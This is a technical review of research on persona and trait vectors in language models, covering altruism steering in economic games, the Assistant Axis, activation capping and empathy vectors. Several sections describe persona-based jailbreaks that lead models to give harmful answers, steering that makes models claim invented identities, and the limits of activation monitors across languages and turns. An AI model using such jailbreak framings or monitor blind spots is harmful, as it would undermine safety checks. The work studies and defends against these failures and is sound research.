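- **Overfishing:** two players take fish from a shared lake at the same time, and the stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays moderately and mutual defection pays nothing.
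- **Apology Game:** the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much to pay back.

The Dictator Game is the clearest measure of altruism, because even a selfish player has a reason to offer a decent share in the Ultimatum Game, and sending money in the Trust Game can be an investment.

### What the instructions changed

Sun and Zhang built the altruism vector in the usual way, from the model's answers to moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions. The dilemmas covered topics such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers.

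They call the instructions "prompt prefixes" and don't say whether they put them in the system prompt or the user's message, so their results are only indirect evidence about system prompts.

For the test, the model played the games under five altruistic prefixes, five selfish prefixes and no prefix, with 50 responses per game. GPT-4.1-mini rated how altruistic each response was, and Sun and Zhang computed each response's projection at layer 20. The paper lists only ten altruism prefixes, so apparently the test reused the ones that had produced the vector and only the games were new. This is a weak held-out test, because Noël's vectors depended much more on the wording of the instructions than on the tasks.

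The altruistic prefixes raised both the ratings and the projections. Games in which those prefixes produced higher-rated responses also had larger projections. Selfish prefixes gave ratings and projections much like those with no prefix. Sun and Zhang say that altruistic prefixes also increased giving in the Dictator Game, but not by how much. They also don't report whether responses with higher projections were more generous than others given under the same prefix.

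### Why selfish instructions changed so little

Sun and Zhang offer two explanations. The model may be self-interested by default, leaving little for selfish instructions to change. Or selfishness and altruism may not be opposite ends of a single dimension, in which case a vector that tracks altruism could miss the effects of selfish instructions.

Decent evidence suggests that the model is self-interested by default. Without a prefix, it gave an average of $15 in the Dictator Game, about half of what people give. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the game and found that most tended to split the money equally, but the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B leaned toward self-interest more often than the others. Some of the selfish prefixes are also mild, including one that recommends "reciprocity and fair exchange" and another that permits help that requires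 little sacrifice. A model that already reasons about payoffs wouldn't have to change much to comply.

Sun and Zhang also point to the negative projections in both conditions, but these are poor evidence because Sun and Zhang did not subtract a baseline. The sign of each projection therefore depends partly on the component that all activations share.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the opposite pattern. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it system prompts that differed only in whether they called it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. Its default is thus 90% of the way from selfish to generous, so the generous instruction changed little. This is consistent with the default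 explanation, which predicts that whichever instruction matches the model's default has the smaller effect.

The way Sun and Zhang built their vector creates a problem for the separate-directions explanation. They subtracted selfish responses rather than neutral ones, so the vector includes, with a minus sign, whatever selfish instructions add to the activations. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the average is (0, 0) without a prefix and (10, 0) with altruistic prefixes. The table shows three possible averages with selfish prefixes.

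| Average under selfish prefixes | Altruistic minus selfish | Projection, altruistic | Projection, no prefix | Projection, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), a short step backward | (11, 0) | 10.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| (0, 10), a long perpendicular step | (10, −10) | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |
| (0, 3), a short perpendicular step | (10, −3) | 9.6 | 0 | −0.9 |

After a long perpendicular step, the no-prefix average would be halfway between the other two. Sun and Zhang found it close to the selfish average, which fits either short step. So the selfish prefixes probably moved the activations much less than the altruistic ones, whatever the direction. This assumes that a prefix has roughly the same effect in a game as in a moral dilemma. If it doesn't, the vector could still miss a large movement.

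### An experiment to separate the explanations

The direct test is to measure the selfish shift by itself. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, call a comparison between opposites *bipolar* and a comparison between a concept's presence and its absence *unipolar*. Sun and Zhang's vector is bipolar. Distinguishing between the explanations requires two unipolar vectors from the same games: the altruistic mean minus the no-prefix mean, and the selfish mean minus the no-prefix mean.

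If the model is already self-interested, the selfish shift should be short. Any added text moves the activations, so the experiment should compare this shift with the one produced by a prefix of similar length about something irrelevant, such as writing in complete sentences. If selfishness has its own direction, the selfish shift should be clearly longer than the irrelevant one, and its cosine with the altruistic shift should be near 0 instead of −1. Sun and Zhang's eleven conditions include everything needed for this test except the irrelevant prefix.

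Both explanations could be true, and the direction of a very short shift can't be measured reliably. It would therefore be wise to repeat the experiment on a model with room to become more selfish, such as Llama. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. In one analysis of how eliciting one trait affects another, they exclude near-zero effects on traits that already score at an extreme, because those traits can move in only one direction.

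Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) did the geometric part for sentiment in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, using a model that turns sentences into vectors. They compared three differences of means: positive minus negative, neutral minus negative, and positive minus neutral. The neutral mean lay somewhat off the line from the negative mean to the positive mean, so the three means form a triangle.

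For anyone copying this design, the most informative cosine is the one between the two differences that involve neutral text. The positive-minus-negative vector is the sum of those two differences, so it resembles both almost automatically. Even if the two were perpendicular and equally long, each would have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum.

### Steering toward altruism and away from it

Sun and Zhang also added multiples of the altruism vector to the model's activations, with coefficients from −5 to 5. At a coefficient of 3, average giving in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to $55, more than half of the money. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response in the model's justifications, compared with 0.02 times without steering.

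Negative steering had weak and erratic effects. Choices became slightly more self-interested as the coefficient fell to −2, but below that, offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum games rose again. Anthropic had also found that steering toward a trait generally works better than steering away from it. Sun and Zhang think the pattern supports the idea that altruism and selfishness have different directions.

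A low default can explain why giving fell so little, since a model that gives $15 can't cut its gift by more than $15. Neither a low default nor separate directions would predict that offers would rise again, and the model may have been malfunctioning. Responses became less coherent as steering grew stronger in either direction, and at high strengths the stated reasoning sometimes didn't match the final choice. At −3, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response in the Dictator Game, up from 0.2 without steering, so it wrote more like a payoff maximizer even though it no longer acted more like one. Steering with random vectors of the same length would have shown how much of this was general disruption, but Sun and Zhang report no such control.

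Steering worked in both directions in Llama. Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish prompts and combined those differences into a steering vector. In the Trust Game, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Llama's default was about as low as Qwen's $15 in the Dictator Game, but subtracting the vector still cut the amount sent by more than four-fifths, so a low default doesn't necessarily make negative steering fail.

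Altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one feature, even though a single vector steered Llama in both directions. Zhang and colleagues checked which words each selected feature made more likely. Among the features they linked to strategy, 67.4% promoted words of self-interest such as "zero" and "minimal", and 32.6% promoted words of fairness such as "split" and "equal". Some of these features may have more to do with the number the model is about to write than with a motive, although the same vector had negligible effects on three arithmetic puzzles. If the labels are right, the vector raises one set of features while lowering another, so Llama could have separate features for fairness and self-interest.

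Sentiment steering also works about equally well in both directions. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) steered the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT with a positive-minus-negative vector and measured a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones. Reversing the vector gave ratios of 0.21 and 0.72. So the weak negative steering in Qwen is not a general property of difference vectors, and it may depend on the trait, the model or the instructions.

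### When the language and the choice disagree

Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, most of which involved a player who had behaved badly. Adding the vector raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game. But the model's decisions became less forgiving in the Trust Game, the costly punishment game and the choice between partners.

In the Trust Game scenarios, the other player had previously kept everything the model sent. Without steering, the model tended to sympathize with that player's difficulties and stress what it might gain by investing. With strong steering toward forgiveness, the model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended small transfers of around $30 as a careful sign of trust. The judge rated this language highly forgiving even though the model was sending less money.

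A cautious $30 is arguably still forgiving. The punishment game is less ambiguous. The other player has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. The model decides only whether to punish, so being less forgiving means punishing more often. The partner scenario is weaker evidence because the untrustworthy candidate had cheated other people, not the model.

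Adding the forgiveness vector raises the projection at that layer by construction, and the judge's ratings of the text rose with it, but the model's decisions became less forgiving. A researcher who checked the projection only against the ratings would conclude that it tracks forgiveness. Ratings and decisions can also move in the same direction by different amounts. In the Apology Game, steering toward altruism tripled the altruism rating between coefficients of 0 and 5, but the payment rose by only half.

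The reversal occurred under steering, and Sun and Zhang don't report the same measurements for forgiving prompts, which might change language and choices together. One way to investigate is suggested by their separate vectors for what the model expects of others, which changed its predictions about other players more than the vectors for its own behavior did. How much a model sends in the Trust Game should depend on its forgiveness and its trust in the other player. A prompt that raised only forgiveness could produce forgiving language and a small transfer.

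Using a single judge makes such gaps harder to notice. GPT-4.1-mini selected the responses used to build the vectors, rated the game responses, and extracted the decisions from them. Extracting a dollar amount is easy, but if the judge rates warm language too highly, that bias affects both the vector and the ratings used to check it. Zhang and colleagues avoided using a judge by calculating the average gift from the probabilities Llama assigned to each possible amount.

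Other studies have found similar gaps without looking at activations. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told 12 models, including Qwen2.5-7B, to adopt an agreeable persona. The models then rated themselves much more agreeable on a questionnaire, but they were no more likely to change an answer to a moral dilemma to match a user's opinion. However, the prompt asked only for agreeableness, which is different from giving in to a user. When Zhang and colleagues' prompt named the quality the game measures, one word changed Llama's giving by 27 percentage points.

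*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared models' self-rated altruism with their choices. On average, 24 models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum on an altruism questionnaire but picked the altruistic option in 65.6% of forced choices. The 12-point gap is hard to interpret because the two measures use different scales. The correlation between self-ratings and choices across models avoids that problem. It was 0.36, too weak to distinguish from zero with 24 models, so a model's self-rating was at best a rough guide to its choices.

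## 275 prompted characters and the Assistant Axis

An instruction to be generous or selfish targets one trait, but many real system prompts give the model a whole character with many traits, such as a tutor, a pirate or a ghost. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a study of 275 characters in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They mapped how the characters differ inside each model and where the default Assistant lies among them. They then tested whether a model that has moved away from the Assistant is more likely to give harmful answers.

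### From prompts to role vectors

The researchers drew up the list of roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. The roles include occupations such as editor and consultant, as well as oracles, ghosts and hive minds. Every model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character and a diplomatic one would answer differently.

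GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies by how completely the model took on the role. In full role-play, the model speaks as the character and doesn't mention being an AI. In partial role-play, it still identifies itself as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded the remaining replies, in which the model refused or ignored the role.

For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all tokens in the fully role-played replies, and separately over all tokens in the partially role-played ones. Each average is a role vector. The robot role, for example, could yield a "fully robot" vector and a "somewhat robot" vector if each group had at least ten replies. Unlike a trait vector, a role vector is a plain average, calculated without subtracting an opposite.

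The researchers recorded the default Assistant in the same way. It answered the same questions once without a system prompt and once with each of four system prompts meant to elicit normal behavior, such as "Respond as yourself".

### The main differences between characters

Gemma alone produced 448 role vectors with 4,608 entries each. Principal component analysis finds the main differences among them. It first subtracts the average of all the vectors, leaving only how each character differs from the average character. The first principal component is the direction along which the characters then spread out most, meaning the one that maximizes the sum of their squared projections. The second is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to the first, and so on until no spread is left.

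Suppose there are only four characters, and each has two numbers left after the subtraction:

| Character | Difference from the average | Projection on first component | Projection on second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| Ghost | (−4, −3) | −5 | 0 |
| Teenager | (1.5, −2) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Hive mind | (−1.5, 2) | 0 | −2.5 |

The squared projections add up to 50 on the first component and 12.5 on the second, so the first accounts for 80% of the spread. It separates the consultant from the ghost, but the teenager and the hive mind both project to 0 on it.

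In the real models, a few components account for most of the variation between characters. Lu and colleagues call the space these components define "persona space".

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the spread | Roles at one end of the first component | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, trickster, bard |
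| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | bohemian, wanderer, trickster |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | evaluator, reviewer, consultant | ghost, hermit, wraith |

The first component is much the same in all three models. How strongly each role lines up with it has a correlation above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components differ more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs from collective characters, such as swarms, to individual ones, such as teenagers, while in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic characters.

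Principal components depend on what is in the collection, so a list full of fantastical characters will spread out along whatever separates them from office workers. The researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and got a similar first component, with conscientious, methodical and calm traits at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter ones at the other. So the pattern doesn't depend only on the fantastical characters, although Claude also helped to write the list of traits.

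Persona space explains 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 ordinary chat replies, much less than it explains in the role-plays. If these figures include all the components, a random space with the same number of dimensions would explain about 5% in Llama and 9% or 10% in the other two models. If they include only the first few, a random space would explain far less.

### Where the Assistant lies

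The researchers computed the components from the role vectors alone and then projected the default Assistant onto them, so its position is not an artifact of the method. On each of the first ten components, they measured the Assistant's distance from the nearer end of the characters' range, with 0 at the end and 0.5 in the middle. The distance was 0.03 on the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 on the others. The characters therefore appear to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

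Partial role-plays, in which the model still identifies itself as an AI, may have contributed to this result. There are more role vectors than roles, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen supplied both a full and a partial vector. Some of the spread on the first component may therefore come from the difference between full and partial role-play. Running the analysis on the full role-plays alone would show how much.

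To get a direction with a clearer meaning, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-played role vectors)

A higher projection on this axis means the model is closer to its default. The axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model, and above 0.60 at every layer. Two directions with a cosine of 0.71 can still behave differently. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant did not lie at either end of the first component. The researchers therefore recommend using the subtraction for other models.

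The axis hardly depends on the choice of characters. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it again from Qwen 3 32B with 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. A small sample is enough because averaging over many characters cancels most of what makes each one distinctive and keeps what they share. For the same reason, the axis carries little information about which character the model is playing.

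The characters may also share a style of writing. Yoo and colleagues estimated which words the axis makes the model more likely to use. In 26 languages, the best match was the word "recommendations" or "policies", while the opposite end favored mostly Chinese literary terms. A low projection might therefore come partly from poetic language, even when the model hasn't taken on another identity. Whether the model admits to being an AI also matters, because the judge counted a reply as full role-play only if the model didn't admit it.

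### Predicting harmful answers from an earlier reply

Karny and colleagues' graded-prompt studies compared projections with instructions, while Lu and colleagues compared them with the model's later behavior. Lu and colleagues combined each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which produced 2,750 opening exchanges. They then paired each exchange with each of 440 harmful questions, such as a request for strategies for a ransomware attack, and used DeepSeek-V3 to classify which of the resulting 1.21 million answers were harmful. For each opening exchange, they measured the average projection of the model's first reply on the Assistant Axis and the percentage of harmful questions that the model then answered harmfully.

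The projections and the rate of harm had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, with harmful answers more common after replies further from the Assistant. A linear fit on the projections therefore explains 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harm.

The researchers took the reading before the harmful question appeared, so the answer could not have influenced it. With 440 questions, the standard error of each outcome percentage is at most about 2.4 points, so random error can't account for most of the 73% to 85% of variance that the projection leaves unexplained. The opening exchanges must differ in ways that a single projection doesn't capture.

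The correlation still mixes differences between roles with differences within them. The 2,750 points come from only 275 role prompts, so the ten points for each role aren't independent. This doesn't undermine the basic finding, since even a correlation of 0.39 over 275 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the whole relationship could come from differences between roles, with some roles being both distant from the Assistant and badly behaved.

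A straight line also describes the pattern poorly. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers, but further away, some roles led to many harmful answers and others to few. A harmful answer is therefore unlikely after a reply with a high projection, but may or may not follow one with a low projection. This may make the projection more useful for deciding which conversations a developer should review than a correlation of 0.5 suggests.

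### The angel and the demon

The clearest exceptions are the angel and the demon. Lu and colleagues found that both lie at a similar distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. According to Anthropic, the angel's prompt describes "a celestial guardian embodying pure benevolence". The two prompts move the model away from its usual character in different directions.

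The teenager and the hive mind in the worked example are likewise different characters with the same projection on the first component. The Assistant Axis measures how far the model has moved from its default, but almost nothing else about the character.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what the axis leaves out by studying individual features. It used a sparse autoencoder to extract them from the activations of Gemma 3 4B, then compared the default Assistant with four prompted characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. Among the features that passed the paper's filters at the middle layer studied, the Assistant shared 44 with the prompted characters and 7 with the story characters.

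So a prompted character keeps part of the Assistant and adds features of its own. Many of these appear late in the network: the number of features for concepts such as "dog" or "teacher" rose from 2 at layer 9 to 42 at layer 22. The study used a small model and four harmless characters, so it doesn't show what distinguishes an angel from a demon. But if the same pattern holds for them, the information that separates them is in the added features, and a measure of lost Assistant features wouldn't capture it.

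A practical remedy is to also project the activations onto a trait vector such as evil. The Assistant Axis could flag an unusual persona, and the trait vector could help show whether it is dangerous. When the prompt names its character, reading the prompt is simpler, since anyone could guess that the demon is the riskier of the two. The projection is therefore most valuable when the system prompt doesn't reveal the character, or when the character emerges during the conversation.

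### Steering along the axis

Lu and colleagues used steering to test whether position on the axis affects behavior or merely correlates with it. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play without giving up their identity as an AI. They then asked questions such as "What is your name?" while pushing the activations away from the Assistant.

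Without steering, Qwen in the debugger role said it was Qwen, a language model. With some steering away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. With stronger steering, it said it was C-17, a coder who prays to "the god of the code". All three models took on new identities more often as the steering grew stronger. Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities. At the extreme, the models often shifted into mystical, theatrical prose regardless of the role. Steering far enough from the Assistant thus seems to produce a separate persona, not just a better performance of the prompted one.

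The researchers also steered models that were given persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a character who would willingly help with something harmful. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models got the harmful question alone. Steering toward the Assistant substantially reduced the rate, mostly by making the models give harmless advice rather than refuse. Steering away from the Assistant raised it slightly.

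Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen with a different jailbreak and nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear help with 51.1% of harmful requests. Strong steering toward the Assistant lowered the rate to 22.9%, while steering away from it raised the rate only to 57.7%.

### Capping the projection

Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a method that acts only when the projection drops too low. They call it activation capping:

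h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If h · v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ, so the method sets a floor despite its name.

For example, the activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2 onto the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). With τ = 3, the minimum is −0.8, so the formula adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.48, 2.64), whose projection is 3. With τ = 2, the activation stays at (1, 2).

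The method helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. For τ, they compared four percentiles of the projections from their 912,000 recorded replies and chose the 25th. They say the average Assistant reply also lies near this percentile, which makes sense only if they counted from the Assistant end. In that case, τ is close to the Assistant's typical value, and capping probably nudges many ordinary replies as well as unusual ones.

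With these settings, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts the reduction at roughly 50%. A 60% cut from a starting rate of 65.3% to 88.5% would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful, many times the rate without a jailbreak. The researchers also chose the settings based on their performance on this type of jailbreak, so the reduction might be smaller on new ones.

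Capping leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged, so the model can keep its character. In one conversation, a jailbreak cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading. Under capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it steered the user toward ethical alternatives or refused. This is good evidence that the axis affects what a character is willing to do. The exact direction also matters. Capping along the first principal component was less effective at preventing harmful answers, even though its cosine with the axis is above 0.71.

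A shift along the axis can also accompany a behavior without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026) describes four versions of Qwen 3 32B that were further trained on different accounts of what AI users are like. All four had shifted away from the original model along the Assistant Axis, but capping with Lu and colleagues' published settings did not change how strongly they endorsed the accounts they had learned. Researchers who see a new behavior alongside a lower projection therefore need an experiment like this before attributing the behavior to the persona.

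### The floor in other languages

Setting a floor also assumes that a given projection means the same thing in every conversation. Yoo and colleagues tested this by extracting a separate axis for each of 31 languages, using prompts and questions translated by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation between runs explains little of the difference, since two separate Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886 with each other.

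The default Assistant's position also changed. Its replies in all 30 other languages fell below the English floor on the English axis, so capping would alter them even when nobody had asked the model to play a role. The shortfall was larger for languages rarer on the web.

A low projection in Swahili may mean that the model's Assistant persona is less stable there, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better in such languages. Or the English axis may fit Swahili text badly. Translation errors could add to either effect, because no human checked the prompts. Either way, a monitor used across several languages needs a baseline for each, or it will wrongly report persona changes when only the language has changed.

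Matching the axis to the language made only a modest difference to steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, it gave harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often with each language's own axis than with the English axis. A direction can evidently steer well enough in a language where its readings are very inaccurate.

### Drift without a system prompt

The projection can also fall when the model has no system prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this by having other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Projections stayed near the Assistant's usual range during help with coding and writing, but fell in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

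The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. A numerical summary of that message predicted the projection of the next reply with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. In the conversation with the insider-trading broker, Qwen's projection recovered after the user asked for ordinary explanations, and the model then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Much of the drift may therefore reflect what users ask for as a conversation continues, rather than a gradual slide. It may also reflect topic, since a reply about grief differs from a reply about code even when the persona is the same.

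*ContextEcho* (2026) reports that personas can drift during long agentic coding sessions, based on tests of 23 models from 10 organizations. This doesn't conflict with the earlier 15-turn result, because these sessions are much longer and the study measured behavior instead of activations. An exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted late in the session, largely restored the models' usual manner, which agrees with the finding that recent text has a strong influence.

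### Readings on the user's words

Lu and colleagues took all their projections from the model's own replies. A monitor could also read the activations while the model processes the user's message, which would give an earlier warning. This would work only if the persona is present in the activations at that point.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) examined this in a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They used one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, in which a user gradually leads the model to claim that it is conscious. They ran it once normally and once with capping on the model's own tokens only, which kept the model in its Assistant persona while it was writing. On the model's tokens, the projections fell in the normal run and stayed near the Assistant in the capped run, as expected. On the user's tokens, the projections were almost identical in the two runs.

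So the projection on the user's words did not show which persona had been speaking. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the same direction to represent the user during the user's turn. A simpler possibility is that the projection on that turn mostly reflects the wording of the user's message. Either way, it would be a poor guide to the model's persona. Beckmann and Butlin describe the evidence, which comes from one conversation and one direction, as preliminary.

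If the persona disappears from the readings during the user's turn, the model may recover it from the intermediate results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones. In another experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited these stored results after the model had adopted the conscious persona. They shifted them toward the Assistant at layers 32 to 47, and only for tokens that the model had written. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit and as a language model in all ten with it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

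The visible text was the same with and without the edit, so the model must have relied partly on stored traces of its earlier persona. This matters for monitoring because a low reading on one of the model's replies can have consequences several turns later, even if readings on the user's words in between look normal.

However, the Assistant still influences the user's turn. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user says that a coin toss will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to predict heads or tails. After training as an assistant, Qwen 2.5 14B gave about an 83% probability to the result that led to the harmless task. Models without that training stayed close to the 50% expected of a fair coin.

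These results are compatible because they come from different measurements. Nguyen compared models before and after training and found a preference that mostly emerged in later layers. Beckmann and Butlin compared two personas in one trained model, using a single direction at the middle layer. Training could leave a lasting preference that affects predictions about the user, while the projection on the Assistant Axis changes with the speaker.

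Danilov and colleagues found features in Gemma 3 4B that make a role-playing model step out of character and speak as the Assistant. Amplifying these features had this effect only when the steering covered at least part of a user turn. The user's tokens may therefore help determine the next persona even if that persona isn't visible in their projections.

The model's own tokens are the safest place to measure its current persona. The best candidate for measuring it before the reply is the end of the prompt, where a few formatting tokens close the user's turn and open the model's. Danilov and colleagues found that the last of these tokens gained more speaker-related features than any other position they studied, rising from 18 at layer 9 to 90 at layer 22. Averaging over the user's message would dilute this signal with tokens that describe the user. The final word of the message could also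 be misleading, even though it is only a few tokens earlier.

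## Persona prompts that change expressed empathy

The Assistant Axis reduces a whole character to one number, but even a single trait can be too varied for that. Empathy, for example, includes both warmth and an understanding of what is wrong, and a friend can show one without the other. A September 2026 study of expressed empathy therefore built three vectors, one for each part of the trait, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The researchers then gave the models personas such as "cynical person" and "engineer", and found that on average about 3% of a persona's effect on the activations lay along the three vectors.

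### Three parts of supportive empathy

The three parts come from Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt rating scales, most of them from face-to-face therapy, to short written replies on support forums. Their framework, EPITOME, gives each reply three separate scores from 0 to 2. Their examples all answer someone who writes "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

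| Part | What the reply does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings the person hasn't stated | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

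A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three. A persona that makes a model more practical can therefore lower its scores without making it unkind.

Sharma and colleagues trained eight annotators by phone and had them label 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer-support network. Their agreement averaged 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good for such a subtle judgment, but the annotators still disagreed in many cases.

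### Vectors from replies that people wrote

Most persona vectors come from text that a model wrote when instructed to show the trait. In the 2026 study, they came from human replies instead. The researchers removed short posts and posts related to self-harm from the Reddit pairs, then presented each remaining post as the user's message and the human reply as the model's. For each part of empathy, they subtracted the mean activation for replies that lacked it from the mean for replies that showed it. The system prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant.

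This avoids confusing a trait with the instruction to show it, but it introduces other differences. The usual method uses the same questions on both sides so that topics cancel out, whereas warm and cold Reddit replies may respond to different posts. Strong examples can also be scarce. Of the 3,081 Reddit replies that Sharma and colleagues labeled, 148 expressed emotion strongly and 899 weakly. The vector for emotional reactions must therefore be built from either a few examples or mostly mild ones.

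The researchers steered with each vector at layer 15 and had automatic classifiers score the replies to 200 support seekers. Each cell below gives the average scores with the vector subtracted (α = −1), without steering (α = 0), and with the vector added (α = 1).

| Vector and matching score | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.65 / 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 1.14 / 1.24 | 0.74 / 1.03 / 1.15 |
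| Interpretations | 0.28 / 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.24 / 0.59 |
| Explorations | 0.04 / 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.07 |

Every vector moved its own score in the expected direction in every model, but some of the changes were small. Adding the emotional-reactions vector in Llama raised the score by only 0.08. In a later check with differently selected examples, the gain was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.10. The small effect matters because the researchers used the same vector for their main analysis of personas.

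A higher score doesn't always mean more empathy. One post described lying on the grass on the way home and urged everyone to enjoy nature. With the interpretation vector added, Mistral agreed at length that nature is rejuvenating, and its interpretation score rose from 0 to 2, which is generous for a reply that says little about the writer's feelings. The researchers also caution that the explorations vector may do little more than make the model write questions.

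The vectors also affected each other's scores. In Llama, adding the exploration vector lowered the emotional reactions score by 0.12, although the two vectors were nearly perpendicular. The researchers suggest that questions left the model less room for sympathy. The choice of examples also contributed, as the drop shrank to 0.05 when the researchers matched the positive and negative replies on the other two labels.

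The interpretation vector pointed partly away from the other two, with cosines of −0.28 and −0.43 in Llama. The researchers removed from each vector whatever it shared with the others, restored its length and steered again. The emotional reaction vector kept its full effect, the exploration vector kept 84% and the interpretation vector kept only 50%. The part removed from the interpretation vector made up about 27% of its squared length. A modest share of a vector can therefore account for much of its effect, though effects this small are hard to measure precisely.

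How much trait vectors overlap depends partly on how researchers divide up the traits. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found nearly perpendicular vectors for the traits in two established personality frameworks and clearly correlated ones for an ad hoc list. Making the vectors exactly perpendicular hardly changed the models' behavior.

Instructions didn't isolate the parts of empathy either. One prompt told the models to reflect the seeker's situation, show understanding and ask one open-ended question. The models asked the question but showed no more understanding, at least as the classifier measures it. Exploration scores rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points, interpretation scores changed by no more than 0.1, and Qwen's score for emotional reactions fell from 1.37 to 0.90.

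### Ten personas and the same 200 seekers

To test personas, the researchers put "You are a {persona}" before each of 200 posts, using the same posts for every persona. This sentence was apparently in the user's message, so the test is indirect evidence about system prompts. The table shows how each persona's average score for emotional reactions differed from the baseline, "You are a person".

| Persona | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
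|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.175 | +0.095 | +0.155 |
| Cynical person | −0.550 | −0.735 | −0.385 |
| Female | +0.030 | −0.055 | −0.030 |
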